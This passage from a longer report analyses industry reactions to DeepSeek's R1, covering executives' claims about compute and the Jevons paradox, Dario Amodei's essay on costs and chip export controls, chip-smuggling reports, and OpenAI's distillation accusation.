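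After the market fell, Brundage returned to the subject in an essay, *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, describing R1 as the latest instance of a pattern he had seen from inside OpenAI. Each time OpenAI reached a new level of performance, he wrote, others matched it within months or at most a few years, usually for much less money because they could build on published techniques. The companies with the most compute then benefited from those savings when they next trained a model. He credited this cycle with cutting OpenAI's API prices by more than 90% over time.

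So far he agreed with his former colleagues. But he also said, as they did not, that if talent and compute were all anyone needed, the US had no secret ingredient to protect and would not have a monopoly on AI that exceeded human abilities.

### Microsoft, Mistral and Musk

Nadella defended his optimism to investors on 29 January, the same day Zuckerberg spoke to Meta's. He said on Microsoft's earnings call that DeepSeek had "some real innovations", including some things that OpenAI had also found in o1, and that everyone would now use them (Microsoft, 2025). He presented DeepSeek's efficiency as normal, saying that Microsoft typically saw the performance it got for its money more than double with each generation of hardware, and improve more than tenfold with each generation of models because of better software.

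"This is all good news as far as I'm concerned," he said of cheaper AI. He recalled that when companies moved from their own machines to the cloud, they ended up buying more servers in total. That was easier for Microsoft to say than for OpenAI, in which it was a major investor, because Microsoft rented out computing power and could sell access to anyone's model. It had added R1 to its catalogue that day.

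He was more careful about how quickly to buy chips. "You don't want to buy too much of anything at one time," he said, because hardware and software kept improving so fast. This tempers the optimism of his post, since rapid progress can leave a company with expensive machines it should have bought a year later, even if total demand for compute rises. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said capital spending had reached $22.6 billion in the quarter, would stay near that level for the next two, and would keep growing in the following financial year, but more slowly.

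Microsoft's shares fell after the call, although its revenue and profit had beaten forecasts. *Here's why Microsoft's stock got pummeled* (Kahn, 2025) linked the fall to worries about the cost of AI and about DeepSeek. Another reason was that growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had come in at the bottom of the company's forecast range, which was the first thing an analyst asked about.

Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models, gave the friendliest response. It released a small model on 30 January and wrote in the announcement, *Mistral Small 3*, of "exciting days for the open-source community". The company said the model complemented large reasoning models such as DeepSeek's and could serve as a base for developers who wanted to add reasoning. R1 competed with Mistral's models too, but DeepSeek had published a method for adding reasoning that made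 Mistral's base models more useful.

Musk spoke at greater length at a business summit held by the German newspaper WELT at the end of January. He praised DeepSeek's team and expected it to do "many great things", according to TechNode's *Elon Musk comments on China’s DeepSeek at WELT summit* (2025). But he denied that R1 was "some complete revolution in AI", and said xAI and others would soon release better models. Around the same time, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay on DeepSeek's costs and chips.

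### Google's claim to be cheaper already

Google's leaders responded later than most, and only they claimed that their company's models were already more efficient than DeepSeek's. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, called DeepSeek "a tremendous team" in Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* on 4 February, but said that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking were among the most efficient models available, "including comparing to DeepSeek's V3 and R1". He said Google offered the best combinations of cost, quality and speed because it designed its own chips and tuned everything from the hardware up to the model.

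Pichai gave no costs to support this claim. When an analyst asked how much Google's chips lowered the cost of a million tokens, he said Google's prices already reflected the advantage. Outsiders could therefore check only the prices, and as with DeepSeek's, they could not tell whether low prices came from efficiency or from a willingness to accept a thin margin.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the most dismissive of the executives. In Paris on Sunday 9 February, he said DeepSeek's model was "probably the best work" to have come out of China, but that there was "no actual new scientific advance", NBC Miami reported in *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*. The next day he told Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, that DeepSeek seemed "to have only reported the cost of the final training round" and was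 "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". He said Gemini did better for its cost, but that Google didn't "talk about it very much".

Hassabis was right about what the $5.6 million covered. But DeepSeek's report had stated the exclusions, so "misleading" described the headlines better than the report. No one could check his claim about Gemini's training without figures from Google.

Altman gave a similar verdict on *The Times*'s technology podcast, released on 11 February, saying that DeepSeek "did some nice work". He acknowledged that users had liked its chain of thought, but did not regard it as a research breakthrough, according to KrASIA. He also said that OpenAI had known stronger competitors would arrive at some point, but that the timing had surprised him.

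Whether people saw R1 as a breakthrough depended partly on where they worked. OpenAI had used similar ideas months earlier, so Altman could truthfully say that it had learned little that was fundamental from DeepSeek. Researchers elsewhere had not seen those ideas written down and working. Meta had no reasoning model and hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons thought that more efficient steam engines would increase the country's total coal use, because they would make steam power so much cheaper that people would find many new uses for it. He meant this as a warning. The Economist, in an article that the forum user yesman reposted, recalled his fear that Britain would exhaust its coal and shrink to its "former littleness". Nadella presented the same effect as good news, since a company that sells computing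 power gains when people use more of it.

Suppose a chatbot company answers 1 million questions a day, and each answer takes 10 units of compute, for a total of 10 million units. Its engineers then find a way to produce the same answers with 1 unit each, and the company cuts its price by 90%.

- If people ask 5 times as many questions, the company needs 5 million units a day, half of what it used before.
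- If they ask 10 times as many, it needs 10 million, and nothing has changed.
- If they ask 20 times as many, it needs 20 million, twice the original amount. Only this case is the Jevons paradox.

Total compute therefore rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the cost falls. Economists measure how strongly people respond to a change in price with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If cutting the price by a factor of k multiplies use by k^ε, total compute changes by a factor of k^(ε−1), so it rises only if ε is greater than 1. In the example, an elasticity of 0.7 gives the fivefold increase in questions and 1.3 gives the twentyfold one, so a fairly modest difference in how people respond determines whether the world needs half as many chips or twice as many.

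None of the executives estimated this number. Altman came closest in *Three Observations*, an essay that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 February. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI fell about tenfold every 12 months, and that "lower prices lead to much more use". His example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is several times larger than his rule would predict. "Much more use" is too vague to show whether AI would need more chips. If the whole tenfold fall came from needing less compute, use of that level of AI would have to grow more than tenfold every year to require more chips.

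There was some evidence of strong demand. Microsoft's AI business had reached annualised revenue of $13 billion, up 175% in a year, while AI was getting cheaper to run. Microsoft and Google told investors that customers wanted more AI computing than the companies could supply. But models had also improved that year, and many businesses were trying them for the first time, so some of the growth would have happened without price cuts.

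Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, was more careful than most. In *Three takeaways from DeepSeek’s big week* he wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether R1 would reduce demand for compute, and that lowering the price of a good can "sometimes" raise total spending on it. He expected this to happen with AI because he saw almost no long-run limit on the demand for intelligence.

OpenAI's researchers relied on a somewhat different argument, which people often confused with Jevons's. Brown and McAleer expected labs to spend whatever they saved on building better models, so their argument did not depend on users asking more questions. In his essay, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the cost by the same factor. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets a lab take one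 step that would have cost ten times as much without spending more, but the lab still has to spend more to take the next one. This argument depends on investors continuing to fund those steps and customers valuing the results.

### The speakers had spending to defend

Sceptics pointed out that the people making these arguments had already committed large sums to data centres. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Standard, noted that Altman was resisting the idea of cheaper progress in his posts while OpenAI and SoftBank led a $100 billion infrastructure project. Pichai made his remarks on the same call where Alphabet announced $75 billion of capital spending for 2025. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) said Nadella had put "a happy spin" on the episode.

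This objection doesn't refute the Jevons argument, but it makes chief executives' support for it weaker evidence. They would very likely have said that compute still mattered even if they privately doubted it, because otherwise they would have had to tell shareholders that they had overspent. Agreement among several of them adds little, since they shared this incentive. Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America analysts also invoked the paradox in a note to clients on 28 January, though they too were predicting demand, not measuring it.

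Brundage is a more credible source here. He had left OpenAI, had no data centres to justify, and made his case for compute before the market fell. He wasn't neutral either, because he favoured strict controls on chip exports to China, which make little sense if chips don't matter. But his reasoning can be checked against a complaint DeepSeek's founder made in 2024 that he could not get enough advanced chips. The founder had nothing to gain then from reassuring Nvidia's shareholders.

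### What each speaker conceded and disputed

| Speaker | Conceded | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Porat, Alphabet (Davos week) | The US lead was not guaranteed | That China had caught up |
| Wang, Scale AI (23 January) | DeepSeek was level with the best American models | That it had only the chips it admitted to |
| Brundage, formerly OpenAI (from 25 January) | The US could not keep a monopoly | That R1 made compute or export controls less important |
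| Altman, OpenAI (27 January, 11 February) | R1 was impressive for its price, and its timing a surprise | That it was a research breakthrough, or that compute mattered less |
| Chen, OpenAI (late January) | R1 was at o1's level, and DeepSeek had found some core ideas independently | The importance people gave to its cost |
| Brown and McAleer, OpenAI (late January) | Better algorithms could achieve a lot with little compute | That this was an alternative to scaling |
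| Nadella, Microsoft (22–29 January) | DeepSeek had made real innovations | That cheaper AI was bad for Microsoft |
| Mistral (30 January) | R1 was good for open models | Nothing |
| Musk, xAI (27 January and later) | The team was talented | That R1 was a revolution, or that DeepSeek had been open about its chips |
| Pichai, Google (4 February) | The team had done very good work | That DeepSeek was more efficient than Google |
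| Hassabis, Google DeepMind (9–10 February) | R1 was probably China's best work | The cost claims, and that the science was new |

The objections to DeepSeek differed. Wang and Musk suspected it of hiding chips, which would make its achievement less remarkable than it looked. Hassabis thought the reported cost covered only the final training run and complained that people had mistaken it for the total. Nadella and Chen accepted DeepSeek's efficiency and said they would have expected it.

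## Dario Amodei's essay on DeepSeek's costs and on chip export controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell sharply. He accepted DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure, took seriously the report that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, and explained how they could both be true. He also argued that R1 made US controls on selling such chips to China more important, at a time when people were asking whether the controls had failed.

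Amodei had called for stronger chip export controls before R1, in an op-ed a few weeks earlier with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser. In the essay, he took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained on Western models' outputs, and he mostly set aside whether DeepSeek threatened Anthropic's business. He answered objections in an interview with ChinaTalk, published on 5 February.

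### Why cheaper models need not mean fewer chips

Amodei began with scaling, which he had helped document at OpenAI. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

Better methods and hardware lower the cost of every point on that curve. If an improvement doubles efficiency, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei wrote that every leading lab regularly finds small improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of 2x, and very occasionally finds one of 10x. These gains multiply, so four of the small ones roughly double efficiency. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms alone made training 1.68 times more efficient each year. He guessed that the combined gain from methods and hardware was now about 4x a year, but did not show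 how he arrived at this. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis report published two days after his essay, also cited estimates of 4x.

Like OpenAI's researchers, Amodei expected labs to spend these savings on smarter models rather than buy fewer chips. He called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling".

Amodei wrote that reinforcement learning had recently added a second scaling curve, and that every lab was still near the start of it. Labs were spending so little on this stage of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could make a good reasoning model cheaply if they started from a strong pretrained model. He expected this to end quickly, because labs were already working to raise their spending on the stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

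Amodei guessed that making R1 had cost very little once V3 existed, and DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 supported his guess. Patel and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that DeepSeek left the amount of computing out of its paper because the figure would have revealed that the company had more chips than people thought.

### V3, R1 and R1-Zero

Amodei wrote that V3, the base model for R1, was "actually the real innovation" and should have caught people's attention a month earlier, as it had caught Anthropic's. He credited DeepSeek with pushing the mixture-of-experts design further than anyone before and with improving the key-value cache, where a model stores its work on earlier text so that it needn't repeat it for each new token. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's method shrank this cache by about 93% compared with a standard design, which reduces the hardware needed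 to answer each request. Amodei found R1, which added reasoning to V3, "much less interesting" and said it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

Epoch AI independently reached a similar view. It judged that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a good, cheap and fast base model, and that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024.

Amodei's essay doesn't mention R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained without worked examples. On the same day, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) called it "significantly more important than R1". ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, had assumed that a reasoning model needs people to write or label good reasoning steps, which is slow and limits the subjects a model can learn. R1-Zero scored 14% on the foundation's puzzles and R1 scored 15.8%, so leaving out the human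 examples lowered the score very little in this test. OpenAI's o1 scored between 20.5% and 35%, depending on how much computing it used. ARC Prize saw R1-Zero as a prototype for training that might one day need no human input.

One could argue in Amodei's defense that OpenAI already had these ideas, though it had not published them. A user called m-ric suggested that Amodei might have an interest in playing down reasoning models because Anthropic did not sell one. The suggestion appeared in *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a post on the community blog of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

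ARC Prize's claim is also limited because its puzzles resemble the mathematics and coding problems DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The foundation itself thought that models still needed human examples to reason well across a wider range of subjects.

### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

To show that V3's cost was unremarkable, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, though he declined to give an exact figure. The Decoder noted that this was far less than recent rumours had suggested, and that Amodei also denied a story that Anthropic had trained Sonnet with the help of a larger, unreleased model. For $6 million, DeepSeek had therefore come close to a model that cost perhaps $20–50 million, rather than one that cost American companies billions.

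Amodei went further, writing that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". His reasoning has three steps:

1. The cost of a given level of ability falls by about 4x a year. A model as good as Sonnet, trained a year later, should therefore cost about a quarter as much.
2. V3 is weaker than Sonnet. Amodei put the difference at about 2x on the scaling curve, which means that a model only as good as V3 would have cost half as much as Sonnet in the first place.
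3. Together these make 4 × 2 = 8, so a model like V3 should cost about an eighth of what Sonnet did.

DeepSeek's estimate for V3 was $5.576 million, and eight times that is $44.6 million, so V3 was ahead of the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. Amodei knew whether it did, but his readers could not tell, because his figure for Sonnet, "a few $10M's", might mean $30 million or $50 million.

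The $45 million threshold also depends on a full year's gap between the two models. Amodei dated Sonnet's training to 9–12 months before his essay and V3's to November and December 2024. He described the American models as 7–10 months older. If costs fall 4x a year, they fall by a factor of 4^(7/12), or about 2.2, in seven months and by about 3.2 in ten. The table shows how the threshold changes with the length of the gap and his other assumptions.

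| Assumptions | Expected fall in cost | V3 is ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's: one year at 4x a year, V3 weaker by 2x | 8x | $45 million |
| Ten months at 4x a year, V3 weaker by 2x | 6.3x | $35 million |
| Seven months at 4x a year, V3 weaker by 2x | 4.5x | $25 million |
| One year at 4x a year, V3 as good as Sonnet | 4x | $22 million |
| One year at 1.68x a year (the 2020 estimate), V3 weaker by 2x | 3.4x | $19 million |

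V3 could therefore have been ahead of the trend on Amodei's own dates, even if Sonnet had cost only $30 million to train. He also pointed to a steeper fall than V3's, though in API price rather than training cost. Sonnet's API price was about a tenth of GPT-4's 15 months earlier.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objected to Amodei's claim that V3 was weaker by 2x. In a post read aloud on the A-OK podcast as *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, he called the essay "quite painful to read", though he admired Anthropic and used Claude for difficult coding. Wolf complained that Amodei had relied mainly on tests that Anthropic had not published, and had compared DeepSeek's openly published cost with a vague one.

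The public results were mixed. According to ARC Prize, V3 had scored around 40% on the AIME, against Sonnet's 16%, while Sonnet was better at fixing real software. Amodei acknowledged that V3 was stronger on "some very narrow tasks" and thought the 2x figure was generous to DeepSeek, though someone who cared more about mathematics than coding could reasonably have disagreed.

In the post, m-ric raised a problem with the dates. The Sonnet that was so good at coding was a newer version, released by Anthropic in October 2024. If its coding ability came from later training, V3 was competing with a model only a couple of months older, and the trend would imply a much smaller fall in cost. Amodei may have been referring only to the date of the pretraining, which both versions of Sonnet could have shared.

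Other analysts supported Amodei's broader view. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency. Patel and colleagues called falling costs a regular feature of AI and said they would not be surprised by another fivefold drop before the end of 2025. But they credited DeepSeek with being first to reach this combination of cost and ability. Amodei agreed that it mattered who got there first, and called it "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese company had done so for the first time. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too.

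The essay gives good reason to reject the idea that DeepSeek was hundreds of times more efficient than its American rivals. Amodei's stronger claim, that V3 was no better than the trend, depends on a number he did not disclose.

### The dispute over 50,000 chips

DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered one training run, and Amodei thought the company's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. He relied on reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, which he valued at about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many.

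Amodei had previously told interviewers that DeepSeek had "50,000 H100's", and Alexandr Wang had said the same. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei corrected the claim, calling it "a subtly incorrect summary of the reporting". The H100 is the best-known Hopper chip, but Nvidia also made two Hopper models for China, the H800 and the H20, to comply with successive US export rules. SemiAnalysis, the source of the count, thought DeepSeek had access to a mixture of all three.

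| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | US rules on sale to China in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 10,000 | Banned since its release |
| H800 | About 10,000 | Allowed until October 2023, then banned |
| H20 | Most of the rest, with more on order | Allowed |

Amodei thought his correction "doesn't change the situation much". It barely affected his estimate of DeepSeek's resources, but it mattered a lot for whether DeepSeek had evaded the export controls. If all 50,000 chips had been H100s, all of them would have reached DeepSeek despite the rules. SemiAnalysis estimated that only about a fifth were H100s. Amodei told ChinaTalk that those must have been smuggled, or perhaps bought by a Chinese shell company in a country where they were legal. He added that DeepSeek had confirmed none of this.

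Nvidia disagreed, saying on 27 January that DeepSeek's work had used computing power that was "fully export control compliant", according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (2025). Nvidia had an interest in saying so, because evidence of smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter rules on its sales. Some people online suspected that the chips had passed through Singapore, which accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in the previous quarter. But Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* pointed out that Nvidia's filings described shipments there as insignificant. The billing figure reflects where customers were invoiced, so it is weak evidence of where the chips went.

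US officials later made stronger accusations. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP said that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may" have been obtained by getting around export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies* reports that a State Department official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies to obtain restricted chips, and that Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

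The next accusations concerned Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers had dismantled Blackwell chips in foreign data centres and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia called this "far-fetched" (TechRepublic, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

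These accusations mostly come from unnamed sources, and the Blackwell reports are about models that came after R1. But chip smuggling is well established. TechRepublic described a US prosecution involving more than $160 million in H100s and newer H200s. The total of 50,000 chips is still an informed estimate.

### Millions of chips and a "unipolar world"

Amodei's argument for export controls was about far more chips than DeepSeek was believed to have. He thought that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips, cost at least tens of billions of dollars, and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have enough chips by then. If China did too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the US and its allies would have such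 AI, at least for a time, in a "unipolar" world. He thought even a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI.

Amodei wrote that only well-enforced controls could keep millions of chips out of China, since Huawei's chips would not compete with Nvidia's any time soon. He did not think DeepSeek's thousands of chips showed that the controls had failed, because they were never meant to stop purchases that small. He argued that someone might hide $1 billion of trade, but that hiding $10 billion or $100 billion would be hard, and that a million chips would also be physically difficult to smuggle.

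Amodei took DeepSeek's mixture of chips as evidence that the controls were working. Without effective controls, he argued, DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. This is weak evidence, because a company able to smuggle H100s might also buy legal chips, which carry less risk. Amodei wanted the US to ban the H20 too, which the controls still allowed. The H20 is poor for training but good for running models, and reasoning models had made it more useful because they generate a lot of text both in use and during reinforcement learning. The US restricted the H20 in April 2025. The law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) describes this restriction among other new chip rules.

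Several specialists defended the controls in the same weeks. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said lifting them would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*). RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls. Analysts in ChinaTalk argued that the controls would matter even if training never needed 100,000 chips, because Chinese companies would still lack enough computing power to serve users and generate training data.

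Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek itself as an adversary. He wrote that its researchers seemed to be "smart, curious" people who wanted to make useful technology, but he objected to the authoritarian government they had to obey. He told ChinaTalk that he hoped they would come to work in the US, for Anthropic or another company, or would take the dangers of AI more seriously if they stayed in China.

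Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reported on the reaction to Amodei's essay in group chats of Chinese engineers and investors. Many thought he was partly right but had left out important facts. One person's response to him was, "Blowing out someone else’s candle won’t make yours shine any brighter." The newsletter itself called the essay "a bit small-minded".

### Did the controls make DeepSeek efficient?

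Some critics thought the controls had backfired by forcing DeepSeek to become more efficient. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued this two days before Amodei's essay (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that all of DeepSeek's design decisions for V3 "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800", which computes as fast as an H100 but has slower links between chips. With H100s, he wrote, the company would probably have used a bigger cluster and done far less optimisation.

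Epoch AI's analysis supports part of this. DeepSeek spread V3's experts across many chips, so the chips constantly had to send data to one another. Epoch estimated that sending each token to its experts would alone take about 11 days if all the data went over the network between servers. All the traffic between chips together could easily take longer than the 55-day training run. The H800's slower connections within each server made the problem worse. DeepSeek's engineers avoided this delay by having the chips compute while data was in transit and by steering tokens towards experts that were close together.

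Thompson was probably right that the H800 influenced DeepSeek's design, but probably wrong that it explained every decision. The network between servers would have been a bottleneck with H100s too, so DeepSeek had good reason to optimise with either chip. The smaller key-value cache also makes models cheaper to run on any hardware.

Amodei wrote that the export controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations, because the company had only slightly fewer resources than American labs. This is hard to reconcile with Liang's 2024 complaint about the chip embargo. Amodei also told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could work around the H800's slow connections when training models. The restriction may therefore have encouraged such methods without being necessary for them.

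In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), gave a different explanation. Citing internal Nvidia records, he wrote to the US commerce secretary that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains" on the H800. One quotation in the letter credits an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and another gives 2.788 million GPU hours for V3's training. Both match wording in DeepSeek's published report on V3, so on their own they do not show how much Nvidia contributed.

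Even if the controls did make DeepSeek more efficient, they could still serve their purpose. The analysts in ChinaTalk described two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lets smaller developers reach an existing level of ability, and the "performance effect" lets developers with more chips go further. If efficiency doubles, a lab with 2,000 chips can do what once took 4,000, and a lab with 100,000 can do what once took 200,000, but the larger lab still has 50 times as much computing power.

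This defence works if the aim is to stay ahead. It is weaker if models become dangerous at a certain level of capability, because greater efficiency lets more developers reach that level, however far ahead the leaders are.

### A short lead, and who would hold it

Amodei did not expect American dominance to last indefinitely. He told ChinaTalk that the largest feasible lead was about two years, and that the US might spend six months of it making its own systems safe. He argued that if the US and China were level, neither could risk slowing down. He agreed that China would probably catch up in chipmaking in 10 to 15 years. But he considered this almost irrelevant, because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

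Geopolitechs translated a reply to the essay in which a Chinese engineer argued that controls could change the pace of AI's spread but not the outcome. Amodei largely agreed about the long run, so they disagreed mainly about timing. A two-year delay could be decisive if extremely powerful AI arrives within a few years, but if it takes decades, the controls mainly give China a reason to build its own chip industry. In 2026 Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reported that America's lead in models had shrunk from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while the US was tightening its controls. It also rejected the idea that the race would be winner-take-all.

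A spy could also shorten the lead by stealing a finished model's weights. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping the best models from foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging", though possible with help from US intelligence agencies and from AI systems that defend against hackers. He said running a stolen model was fairly easy, but using it to develop the next one was much harder. A thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, so export controls would retain some value even if security failed.

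Other critics doubted that the US should have such a lead. Norton (2025), a journalist at Geopolitical Economy Report, accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. *Why we (don't) need export control* (2025), another post on Hugging Face's community blog, argued that there were more than two possible worlds, because open models could spread power among many countries. It noted that Anthropic had itself made its models available for US defence work. It also warned that the US might one day use the same reasoning against a successful European company.

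Amodei wrote that he wanted to deny authoritarian governments military dominance, not the benefits of AI. He suggested to ChinaTalk that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for work such as developing drugs, and block requests about weapons. This would leave American companies deciding what Chinese users could do, which is much of what the critics objected to. In the long run he wanted an international agreement on AI, and he expected a better one if the US negotiated from a position of strength.

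Wolf thought the essay missed the point that anyone could download DeepSeek's models. A company in Europe or Africa could run them without sending data to China, and several hundred adapted versions were already on Hugging Face. He found the idea of an arms race "artificial" when one side was giving its work away. He also thought open models would make society more resilient, because people would not all depend on one company's data centres.

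Amodei told ChinaTalk that whether a company published its weights was mostly "a red herring". He said the important things were how powerful a model was and how many chips its owner had to run and adapt it. He doubted that a copy on a flash drive would help someone living under an authoritarian government much. Wolf had the better argument about R1, which businesses anywhere could use immediately. But a much more powerful model might be too expensive for most people to run on a large scale, and its developer might choose not to release it.

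### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Anthropic competed with DeepSeek, so its chief executive had a commercial reason to want Chinese labs to have fewer chips. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised his aim as a world under all-powerful AI that is American-owned rather than Chinese-owned. A commentary, *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, found "a hint of hypocrisy" in the essay, which it considered hard to reconcile with his earlier writing.

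Amodei's earlier writing does not support the charge of hypocrisy. In an October 2024 essay, about three months before R1, he had already proposed that democracies block or delay their adversaries' access to chips. The commercial interest is harder to dismiss. He wrote in January 2025 that the controls were "not a way to duck the competition", but his own denial is weak evidence about his motives.

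Amodei's later conduct is better evidence of his motives. In January 2026, after President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei called the decision a "major mistake", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). He also compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted that he was criticising one of his own investors, since Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. In July 2026, as the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight models, he said he did not support a ban. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American labs such as Anthropic from competition, but said "that has never been my goal", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*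 (2026).

Amodei was therefore willing to annoy an investor and to oppose a measure that would have helped his company. But chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals regardless of his motives.

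## The accusation that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs

Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained on Western models' outputs. On 29 January 2025, the day his essay appeared, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and that it suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to "use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

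Nobody has shown publicly that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, and most of the evidence companies have described since January 2025 concerns later models. Even so, by 2026 people in Washington were repeating the accusation as fact.

### What OpenAI said and what it kept back

OpenAI gave the Financial Times no details of its evidence, according to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025), which reproduces much of the newspaper's story. OpenAI's on-the-record statements were also more cautious than the headlines. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), a spokesperson said the company was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more. Another statement that day accused only unnamed "China-based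 companies".

*Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bloomberg, 2025) cited people familiar with the matter, who said that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft alerted OpenAI. A person with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that the two companies had investigated accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's and blocked them. Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek, whose staff were on holiday for the Lunar New Year, did not respond.

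If these sources were right, somebody close to DeepSeek probably broke OpenAI's rules before R1 came out. The sources did not say which models the accounts had queried or what happened to the data. Developers could not use the full version of o1 until December, so any data taken in the autumn would have come mostly from older models or o1's preview. DeepSeek could have used the data for V3, R1 or neither.

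David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further than OpenAI. He told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", but did not describe any. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, took him to mean evidence held by OpenAI. If so, Sacks was repeating OpenAI's claim, and his statement is not a second source for it. He also predicted that American labs would soon try to prevent distillation, which would slow down "some of these copycat models".

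### What it would mean for R1's cost

The accusation came two days after Nvidia's shares fell sharply, and it gave investors another explanation for how DeepSeek had spent so little. If R1 had learned to reason from o1's answers, OpenAI had already paid for much of the work. R1's cost would then show only how cheaply a company can follow a leader. It would not suggest that a company could develop a reasoning model from scratch, or build the next, better one, as cheaply without a more advanced model to copy.

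Ordinary chat data can also save money, because developers otherwise pay people to write and rank answers so that a model learns to respond in a way users like. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that start-ups and academics very commonly train on ChatGPT's outputs because "you get this human feedback step for free". He said he would not be surprised if DeepSeek had done the same.

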